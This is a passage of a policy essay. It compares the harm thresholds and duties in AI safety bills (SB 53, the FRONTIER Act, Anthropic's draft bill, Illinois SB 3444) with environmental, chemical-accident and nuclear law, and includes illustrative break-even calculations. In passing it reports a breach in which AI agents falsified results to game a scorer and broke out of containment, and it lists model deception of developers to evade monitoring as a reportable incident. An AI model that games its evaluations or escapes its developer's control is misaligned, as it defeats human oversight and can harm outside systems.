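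The rule thus set a standard for evidence but no minimum probability. Agencies didn't have to state how likely a harm was, although the Council on Environmental Quality encouraged them to when they had fairly reliable figures. They did have to use methods generally accepted among scientists and report "responsible opposing views" that met the same standard. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since it shows how officials can take an unlikely disaster seriously without inventing a percentage.

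The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a proposed ski resort in Washington State and its effect on a herd of mule deer. A lower court had faulted the Forest Service for omitting a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously disagreed, finding that the Act itself had never required one and that the Council had good reason to steer agencies away from highly speculative harms.

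The rule is no longer in force. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note, traces its end to a 2024 appeals court ruling that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, followed by an order from President Trump in January 2025. The Council removed its regulations that April and made the decision final in January 2026. Pillsbury, another law firm, says each agency's own procedures have replaced them. The stated reason was the Council's lack of authority over other agencies, so the rescission doesn't show that the test for unlikely catastrophes was bad.

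Some harms in the AI bills meet this test more easily than others. Cyberattacks pass easily, given the test results and the Hugging Face breach. Help with weapons also passes, though a fair analysis would have to report the 2025 laboratory trial as opposing evidence. Evasion of control is well documented on a small scale, but to show that it could cause 50 deaths, an analyst would have to explain how such a model could disable a hospital or a power grid. That involves some inference, but engineers know a good deal about how those systems fail.

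The risk of extinction probably doesn't meet the old rule. Prominent researchers take it seriously, but a survey of their opinions isn't a generally accepted method for predicting extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Better evidence could change this. For now, a lawmaker following the rule would have good grounds to legislate against all the listed scenarios at the scale of the harm threshold, but weak grounds to cite extinction as a reason.

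The comparison has an important limit, because the environmental rule determined what agencies had to study and disclose but never banned a project. Evidence that justifies a disclosure duty may not be enough to justify an order to shut down a model.

### A break-even calculation

Posner's method of working backwards needs only three figures. Those used here are illustrative and don't estimate the real cost or effect of any bill. Suppose that compliance costs a developer $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance that its models will cause a disaster by a tenth. The law pays for itself if

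yearly chance × loss × 0.1 > $10 million.

| Loss from the disaster | Yearly chance at which the law breaks even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The first row should worry defenders of the bills, because a 10 percent yearly chance for each developer is high and none of the evidence so far supports a figure like that. Measuring the harm in lives raises the required yearly chance to about 14 percent, since 50 deaths come to only $710 million on the Department of Transportation's scale. On these assumptions, disasters that barely pass the threshold can't justify the law by themselves.

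The middle rows count against the view that only a belief in doom could justify such a bill. NotPetya caused a loss of the size in the second row, so the world has seen about one such cyberattack in a decade. That is a single case, but a person doesn't need any view about extinction to think that one developer's models might add a 1 percent yearly chance of another.

The law can be worth its cost even if no single size of disaster is likely enough to justify it, because the expected losses add up. Suppose the yearly chance is 3 percent for a $1 billion loss, 0.4 percent for a $10 billion loss and 0.04 percent for a $100 billion loss. Each chance is less than half of its break-even figure, but together the expected losses come to $110 million a year. Cutting that by a tenth saves $11 million a year, slightly more than the law costs.

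The last row shows why extinction distorts the debate. Anyone who includes it and puts its yearly chance above one in a million will find the law worthwhile, whatever they think about cyberattacks. In one example, Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which would lower the break-even chance to about one in six million. The evidence can't show whether the chance is one in six million or one in a thousand, so a calculation that depends on this row will persuade only people who already agree with its conclusion.

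The assumption that compliance cuts the risk by a tenth matters as much as the size of the loss. If the law halved the risk, a $1 billion disaster would need only a 2 percent yearly chance to justify it, but if the law cut the risk by only a hundredth, the disaster would have to be certain to happen every year. A skeptic can therefore accept every scenario in the bills and still oppose them because they think published plans and audits don't prevent much.

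Critics can also challenge the $10 million figure. It would be a small sum for a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but it leaves out the cost of delay. If the law delayed a valuable product and the total cost rose to $1 billion a year, even a $100 billion disaster would need a 10 percent chance of happening each year to justify the law.

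## Finding what the threshold triggers

California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 all use a threshold of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the threshold defines the dangers that companies must describe in public documents. In the FRONTIER Act, it lets the commerce secretary switch off a model. In Anthropic's draft, it stops the government from switching off any model whose danger falls below it. A strict bill and a lenient one can use the same number, so what the threshold triggers is a better guide to how much fear a bill reflects.

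### Publication and incident reports

SB 53's threshold triggers the mildest duties. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The Act gives no official the power to stop a release.

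Every large developer has these duties, whether or not its models are dangerous. The harm threshold only determines which dangers the company must cover. If the legislature had kept its earlier figure of 100 people, developers would probably have published almost the same documents.

The threshold affects the rules on incidents less than one might expect. SB 53 and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" but require different amounts of harm.

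| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | As SB 53 |
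| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm needed | Harm needed |

A model's deception doesn't count as a reportable incident if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act shortens the 15 days to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. New York's amended RAISE Act also allows 72 hours.

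In the Hugging Face breach, for example, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require a report. The only clause that might apply covers deception, but the agents' falsifications were small and aimed at a scorer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach would almost certainly count as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it by July 23 at the latest, three days after tracing it to its own agents.

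SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Because of the threshold, an employee who warns that a model might kill ten people isn't covered by that clause. But the Act also protects those employees if they report that a company has broken the Act's rules, and California's general whistleblower law still applies.

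The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or ignores its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. New York's amended law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

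### Audits

Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require them too, and would give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the developer has substantially followed its own framework, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

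The public can't learn from this kind of audit whether a framework is any good, because a company that promised very little and kept its promise would pass. The FRONTIER Act therefore also has licensed assessors apply the benefit test to the largest developers. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any problems, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether those steps are enough.

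The assessor can't order the developer to do anything, but if they find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The harm threshold therefore determines whether the developer faces only a critical report or a possible shutdown.

### A bar on release

The enrolled version of SB 1047 went much further than SB 53. Developers would have had to protect their models from theft, keep the ability to shut down every copy they controlled, hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so moving the threshold would have changed which models they could release. A developer could still have released a model that seemed likely to help hackers do $400 million in damage to a power grid, but probably not one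 that seemed likely to help them do $600 million.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The violation had to cause injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. One injured person could therefore have been enough for a penalty, even though the underlying duty concerned mass casualties and $500 million in damage.

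Earlier versions of the bill were harsher. SC Media's August 2024 article *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* says developers could have faced perjury charges for misleading safety certifications, and lawsuits over poor security practices before any harm had occurred. Amendments that month removed both and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", partly at Anthropic's request. Dean Ball's complaint about perjury therefore had some basis in the version he read, but it doesn't apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

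New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in the 2025 RAISE Act, with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but removed the ban in the 2026 amendments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The harm thresholds changed much less over the same period, so critics who look only at how a bill defines catastrophic harm miss most of what legislators gave up.

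### Suspension by the commerce secretary

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the state laws grants. The order could cover the whole model or only certain customers, uses or safeguards.

The process has two stages. The secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary decides there isn't time. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.

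Before the initial order lapses, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts for 90 days. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. The secretary can then renew the final order any number of times, with new findings each time. A developer that violates an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates one can go to prison for up to 10 years.

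A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but until the final order is issued, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model could therefore lose about $2.5 billion in sales in 45 days before a judge examined the evidence. Because the Act defines "imminent" so loosely, this risk is the strongest argument that the bill is too burdensome.

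The power doesn't require a belief in extinction, however. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight, killing nobody. Aviation officials can act on a much smaller danger than the FRONTIER Act requires. The Act is unusual in that the secretary would have to predict a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet, whereas the aviation officials had a damaged plane to inspect.

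The federal government has also halted AI models without applying a harm threshold. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of federal export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access resumed the next day. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. The threshold in that clause partly protects developers, because it limits when officials can restrict a model on that ground.

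### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft makes that protection much stronger. Politico reported on October 16, 2026 that the company had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* says Anthropic confirmed this the same day. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarizes Politico's report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend one.

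An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, released in June. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) is broader than the draft Politico described. Its options for legislators include barring a developer from releasing further models until it corrects its violations. A missing risk report or an evaluator given too little time could count as a violation, with no need to show that 50 people were in danger. The framework also suggests temporary restrictions in emergencies, which would end if a court didn't uphold them.

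Critics attacked the draft for setting an acceptable number of casualties. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't regulate a model that seemed likely to kill or seriously injure only a few people. This overstates the limit, since the duties to test, publish and report would still apply to such a model. Truthout's headline, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, wrongly suggests that 50 people would have to die first. The test is whether a model poses a risk of such harm, and serious injuries count as well as deaths.

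The rest of the complaint is sound. Suppose officials are certain that one model will kill 40 people next week, while another has a 5 percent chance of killing 60. The expected toll is 40 deaths for the first and three for the second. Only the second could meet the threshold, so a judge could not halt the first, even though it is more dangerous. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act has the same flaw. But that Act's ban on other federal action covers only measures based on imminent catastrophic risk, so another agency could still act against the first model if some other law allowed it.

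Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, reproduced on his blog (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and that it wouldn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, including export controls. His claim about the government's other tools is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of the ban on action by other agencies. He also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

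Anthropic's draft took its threshold figures from California's SB 53 but used them to limit a power to halt models. SB 53 gives officials no such power. As reported, the draft also covers fewer dangers, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which SB 53 includes.

Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Under the federal workplace safety law, the labor secretary also has to ask a judge to stop an imminently dangerous practice. But that law's test is whether the danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, even to just one worker. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's use of a court but undermines its threshold.

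Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI might be irreversible. He claims a breach like the one at Hugging Face "would not trigger anything" under the threshold. Such a breach probably wouldn't trigger the power to halt a model, but Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which describes the breach well.

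Some people who take safety seriously defend the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the main weaknesses are in the emergency power and the government's power to write detailed rules. He adds that limiting both might make sense if one didn't trust a president to use them fairly against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about that after the suspension in June, but it also has a commercial interest in making its products hard to halt.

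Many of the 2024 critics saw SB 1047's threshold as a sign of excessive fear. In October 2026, people who wanted stricter laws attacked a similar threshold as too lax. Each group was reacting to what it thought the threshold would do. The figures alone don't show that a bill is "doomer" legislation, because Anthropic's draft has similar figures but uses its threshold in a way that makes it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model.

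On November 5, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, described the bill as an early, private draft. The bill competes with several others, including a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. According to Semafor, Cruz said their work addresses "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

### A shield from liability

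Illinois SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would instead use a harm threshold to shield developers from liability. The bill, which OpenAI backed, covers "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

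Under the shield, families could lose their claims because a disaster was large, which is an odd result. If a developer's carelessness led to an accident that seriously injured 99 people, they could sue under ordinary law, but if it injured 100, the developer could be immune. A legislator might accept this if lawsuits after a catastrophe would bankrupt a company whose products are valuable. Nuclear law caps reactor operators' liability for a similar reason, but SB 3444 would remove a developer's liability altogether if it met the bill's conditions, which a careless developer could do.

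Few people would call SB 3444 a "doomer" bill, although its threshold is close to SB 53's. Anthropic's June framework takes the opposite position from SB 3444 on liability, saying that following federal rules shouldn't give a company immunity or a safe harbor.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower, less noticed shield that protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over losses that result from a catastrophic risk coming true, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An assessor who carelessly approved a model could apparently be sued if the model killed 30 people, but not if it killed 60. Assessors may need some protection, since no small firm could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the shield weakens their incentive to be careful, so the threat of losing their license has to make up for it.

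### Whether the burdens are too heavy

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online education company Coursera, made one of the best-known objections to SB 1047. He argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, because safety depends on what people do with a model. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. On this view, lawmakers should punish harmful uses and leave developers alone.

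Ng's argument works well when the user is identifiable and afraid of punishment, such as a company that runs hiring software. It works less well for a terrorist making a nerve agent, who is already breaking serious laws and may not care. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit his distinction because OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a law that regulated only uses would still have had to regulate OpenAI. The breach also doesn't fit his comparison to a motor, since a motor can't leave the factory and break into another building.

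Developers of open models had a more practical fear, because they can't recall a model's weights after releasing them or control how other people modify them. SC Media reports that eight members of Congress warned Newsom that SB 1047 could discourage such releases by making developers responsible for harm that others caused. The bill partly addressed this concern. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a model became responsible for the new version. But the fear still made sense, because the original developer had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, which are the kind a criminal would be likely to make.

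SB 53 largely removes the problem, since a developer can release an open model if it publishes the required reports. The FRONTIER Act brings some of it back. A suspension order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It probably wouldn't bind an unrelated person running a downloaded copy. Since an order would achieve little after a model's release, officials would have a strong reason to act before the release, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

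The eight members of Congress also objected that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical mass casualties instead of misinformation and fake sexual images, and that its requirements were "premature" because nobody had agreed on standards for testing models. The second objection was strong in 2024, because a duty of reasonable care is hard to follow without an accepted way to measure the danger. A company that guesses wrong may learn what the law required only when the state sues.

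Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig defended the bill in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). He pointed out that it let companies write their own safety protocols, and that every company building such large models would say it already had one. In his view, they objected because outside auditors and whistleblowers would make those promises enforceable. That fairly answers complaints about paperwork, but it doesn't address the open-model developers' problem that no protocol could control a model after its release.

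In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the coverage threshold and the strictness of the duties, and did not call the bill "doomer" legislation. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a harm threshold and dropped the prohibition on release.

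The companies' objections to SB 53 were similar but milder. OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a simple duty to study a project's effects and led to long court battles over housing. The comparison is imperfect because CEQA lets neighbors and other private groups sue, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53's publication and reporting rules. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This is true, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a belief in doom could justify the burdens SB 53 imposes.

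Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and said the law would formalize practices that it and other companies already followed. If so, the extra cost for the leading developers should be small, mostly for the time of lawyers and safety staff. A company without those practices would pay more. Anthropic could comply easily, so its statement is weak evidence of the cost to a new competitor.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an early dispute showed how its penalties might apply without any harm. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said it had complied with the law. They disagreed about what the framework meant, and nobody had to show that the model had endangered 50 people. This gives developers an awkward incentive to promise less in their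 frameworks, to reduce the risk of violating them.

State officials can also act against AI companies without relying on a harm threshold. According to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If they succeed, the order would burden OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million penalties would.

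## Comparison with chemical accident law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which covers about 12,000 sites in the United States. Under the program, a chemical plant must estimate how far harm would spread if its most dangerous tank emptied in the worst conditions, however unlikely. The rules use the terms "worst-case release" and "catastrophic release", but they concern explosions and gas leaks, not human extinction. Defenders of the AI bills can fairly cite these rules as a partial precedent.

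### How Bhopal led to the American rules

In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where it stopped production after Bhopal, improved the plant's safety equipment and restarted in May 1985. That August the plant leaked a different toxic chemical, aldicarb oxime, and more than 100 people went to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak made it much harder to argue that American plants were safe from such accidents.

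In 1986, Congress required companies to tell local emergency planners about their dangerous chemicals. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, it ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the EPA to write rules on preventing accidents. OSHA issued its rule in 1992. The EPA listed the substances it would regulate in 1994 and issued its main rule in 1996, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a law firm's history of the program. Existing plants had until June 1999 to comply, nearly 15 years after the Bhopal disaster.

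The European Community had legislated earlier, prompted by a 1976 accident at Seveso in northern Italy that released a cloud of dioxin, as IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) recounts. The cloud killed nobody directly. Lawmakers later revised the resulting directive after further disasters, including Bhopal, according to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards*.

### A worst case without a probability

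The EPA's rule appears in the eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, part of the government's online code of regulations. It defines a worst-case release as the one from a single vessel or pipe that would carry harm the greatest distance. The distance ends at an "endpoint", which is a set concentration for a toxic gas and a set pressure for an explosion. For a toxic gas stored under pressure, the plant has to assume that:

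- the full contents of the vessel escape over 10 minutes, at ground level;
- the wind blows at only 1.5 meters per second and the air is very stable, so the gas stays concentrated;
- the temperature is the highest of the past three years;
- alarms, shut-off systems and other safeguards that need power or a person don't work.

A plant can count barriers that work on their own, such as dikes, if they would survive the accident. It can assume somewhat better weather if three years of local data justify it. No step involves estimating how likely the release is. Most plants must also model an alternative that is "more likely to occur", such as a split hose, but the rule doesn't require a probability for that either.

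The calculation is easiest to follow for a flammable gas. Suppose a chemical plant keeps 45,000 kilograms of propane in one tank as a raw material. The rule assumes that the whole amount forms a cloud and explodes, with 10 percent of its energy going into the blast if the plant uses a method based on TNT. Propane holds about ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so a tenth of the propane's energy equals that of about 45,000 kilograms of TNT. The endpoint is a pressure of 1 pound per square inch above normal, enough to break windows and injure people with flying glass. A standard formula gives the distance:

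distance in meters = 17 × cube root of kilograms of TNT

The cube root of 45,000 is about 35.6, so the blast reaches the endpoint about 600 meters from the tank, or a little under 0.4 miles. The plant then has to estimate how many people live within that radius. If the area has 1,000 residents per square kilometer, about 1,100 people do. Most people near the edge of the circle would survive, so the estimate isn't a forecast of deaths.

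The worst-case result affects the plant's duties. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* explains that to qualify for the lightest of the program's three levels, a plant must show that its worst case wouldn't reach any place where the public might be. The plant must also have gone five years without a release that killed or injured anyone off the site. The propane plant would face heavier duties if there were a school 500 meters away. But the worst-case rule doesn't let the EPA close a plant for having a large circle.

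### "Catastrophic" without a number

The EPA's rule defines a catastrophic release as a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that presents "imminent and substantial endangerment to public health and the environment". It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. OSHA's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, uses nearly the same definition but refers to serious danger to employees in the workplace. An explosion that threatened three workers in a control room could therefore count as catastrophic under this definition. The rule also requires employers to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if it hurt nobody.

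American regulators have applied "catastrophic" to industrial accidents for more than 30 years, and the AI bills set a higher threshold for the word than OSHA does. Both facts count against reading "catastrophic risk" in the bills as a sign of apocalyptic beliefs.

The numerical thresholds in the chemical rules are for quantities of chemicals. The EPA's program covers a plant that has more than 10,000 pounds of propane or 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process. The nearest equivalent in the AI laws is the coverage threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The chemical thresholds are easier to defend, because the amount of chlorine in a tank limits how many people it can poison, while a model's training computation gives only a rough idea of what the model can do.

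### The European figures

The European Union's current law on chemical accidents, known as Seveso III, sets numerical thresholds for harm. Annex VI of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lists the consequences of an accident, any one of which obliges a member state to notify the European Commission.

| Measure | Seveso III, for notification | SB 53, for catastrophic risk |
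|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Injuries | Six people on the site, or one outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours | Counted together with deaths |
| Property damage | €2 million on the site, or €500,000 outside it | More than $1 billion |
| Quantity involved | 5 percent of a set amount, even if nobody is hurt | No equivalent |
| Effects in another country | Any | No equivalent |

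The set amount for chlorine is 25 metric tons, so a leak of 1.25 tons, 5 percent of that amount, is reportable even if it harms no one. The annex also covers lasting damage to rivers, lakes and coasts. Under it, states should also report near misses of special technical interest that do not meet the other European Union criteria.

SB 53's death threshold is about 50 times higher than Seveso III's, and its damage threshold is more than a thousand times higher than the European one for damage outside a site. These ratios overstate the gap, because the European thresholds trigger a report after an accident, whereas SB 53's describe the future disasters that a company must plan for. SB 53's own reporting rule is much closer to the European one, since a single injury can be enough to require a report.

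Critics of the AI bills could also cite the low European figures to argue that a law counting a single death addresses ordinary safety, while one that starts at 51 casualties addresses only catastrophe. That fairly describes SB 53's planning duties, but it doesn't show the drafters' motive, because a high threshold also spares companies from planning for smaller accidents. Copying Seveso III's figures into SB 53's definition would make the law less focused on catastrophe and more burdensome.

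### What industry objected to

There is little sign that chemical companies called the worst-case rule alarmist the way critics called SB 1047 a "doomer" bill. Some did complain in the 1990s that publishing such improbable scenarios would frighten neighbors for no good reason, but they didn't accuse the EPA of believing the scenarios were likely. EPA guidance on the rule calls worst-case releases "hypothetical."

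The bigger fight was over the original program's decision to make risk management plans public. Security officials feared that terrorists could use a national database of worst cases to choose targets. In 1999 Congress limited access to the parts that described the consequences of a chemical release. People could still read them on paper in federal reading rooms, but couldn't copy them. The same law addressed a complaint from fuel dealers about cost by exempting propane and similar fuels when companies burn them as fuel or sell them to the public.

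The EPA responded to other objections about cost by keeping the analysis simple. Plants with the least dangerous processes have the fewest duties, and the agency offers free software for the calculations. EPA (1999), its guidance, lists the data a plant needs on each toxic gas and liquid, so a small company can look up values instead of hiring a modeler.

AI developers face a similar conflict over publication, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a nerve agent could itself help that person. Developers could follow the 1999 compromise by giving officials the full analysis and the public a limited version. The FRONTIER Act's audits already work roughly this way.

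### The program in 2025 and 2026

The Obama administration added duties to the program in 2017, the first Trump administration removed most of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024. The 2024 rule requires some plants to consider safer technology and hire outside auditors, mostly by May 2027. On March 12, 2025, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule.

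On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed undoing much of the rule. Existing plants would no longer have to analyze safer technology, and the EPA would either drop the outside audits or require them only after two reportable accidents in five years, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The public would lose the right to request hazard information directly from plants. The EPA's online tool would also leave out the analysis of off-site consequences, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The agency expects the changes to save companies about $240 million a year.

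The EPA extended its comment period to May 11 (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates*, 2026). In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). In late September, the environmental law group Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal.

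None of the main changes would abolish the worst-case analysis. In October 2026 the EPA delayed the deadline for plants' response plans under a related rule on chemical spills into water from 2027 to 2030, but the duty to plan for certain worst-case discharges "remains in effect", according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026). An administration that wants lighter regulation has kept worst-case planning in both programs while objecting to particular duties and their cost. Critics of the AI bills could do the same without discussing anyone's belief in doom.

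Both sides in the chemical dispute also argue from the same accident record. The EPA notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule took effect, and infers that the older rules were working. Earthjustice, which wants to keep the 2024 rule, reports in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that covered plants have had more than 2,800 accidents since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. Neither set of figures shows what the 2024 duties would achieve, because most of those duties haven't started.

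Earthjustice's totals also show how high the AI bills' thresholds are. At most two of the 2,800 accidents could have killed more than 50 people, and at most six could have done more than $1 billion in property damage. The average property damage per accident was about $2.4 million. A chemical law that covered only harms of the size in SB 53 would have excluded nearly every accident in the record.

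### How far the comparison helps each side

The EPA's Risk Management Program requires a plant to assume that its alarms fail on a hot, nearly windless day, whereas SB 53 covers only foreseeable and material risks. The rules for propane tanks therefore assume far worse conditions than SB 53 does for frontier models, which is strong evidence against the view that planning for improbable disasters shows a belief in doom.

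The chemical rule works because it leaves little to individual judgment. The EPA specified the size of the release, the weather and the endpoint, which avoided the speculation that had led the Council on Environmental Quality to drop its own worst-case requirement. Two engineers assessing the same tank should get similar distances to the endpoint. Physics also limits those distances, since doubling the reach of a propane blast takes eight times as much propane.

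Nobody can calculate a worst case this way for a frontier model. A developer could borrow part of the method by assuming that its active safeguards fail, and researchers already test models with their safety classifiers switched off. But no formula turns a test score into a number of casualties, which depends on who uses the model, what else they have and how well their targets are defended. Users may also find new abilities after the model's release. An AI law that demanded a worst case without prescribing assumptions, which SB 53 does not do, would invite the speculation that the Council wanted to avoid.

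The two fields also differ in their accident records. Congress acted on chemical plants after the leaks at Bhopal and Institute, when a deadly leak had already happened. No disaster of the size the AI bills describe came before them. The Hugging Face breach was a warning, as Institute was, but it hurt nobody. Chemical regulators can also check their rules against thousands of smaller accidents, while AI regulators have only a handful of incidents.

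Experience with known substances has limits too, because a list of known dangers can miss one that has already killed people. Ammonium nitrate caused the explosion in West, Texas, but it isn't on the EPA's list, so the plant didn't have to include it in a worst-case analysis. AI laws that list only a few kinds of conduct could have the same weakness.

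## Comparison with nuclear law

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. It settled who would pay after a reactor accident that might kill thousands of people and bankrupt the plant's owner. No American reactor had had such an accident, and nobody could say how likely one was. Nuclear law is therefore a closer precedent for the AI bills than chemical plant law, since Congress acted on chemical plants only after Bhopal. But the companies that wanted to build reactors asked for the Price-Anderson Act themselves.

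### Why the industry wanted a catastrophe law

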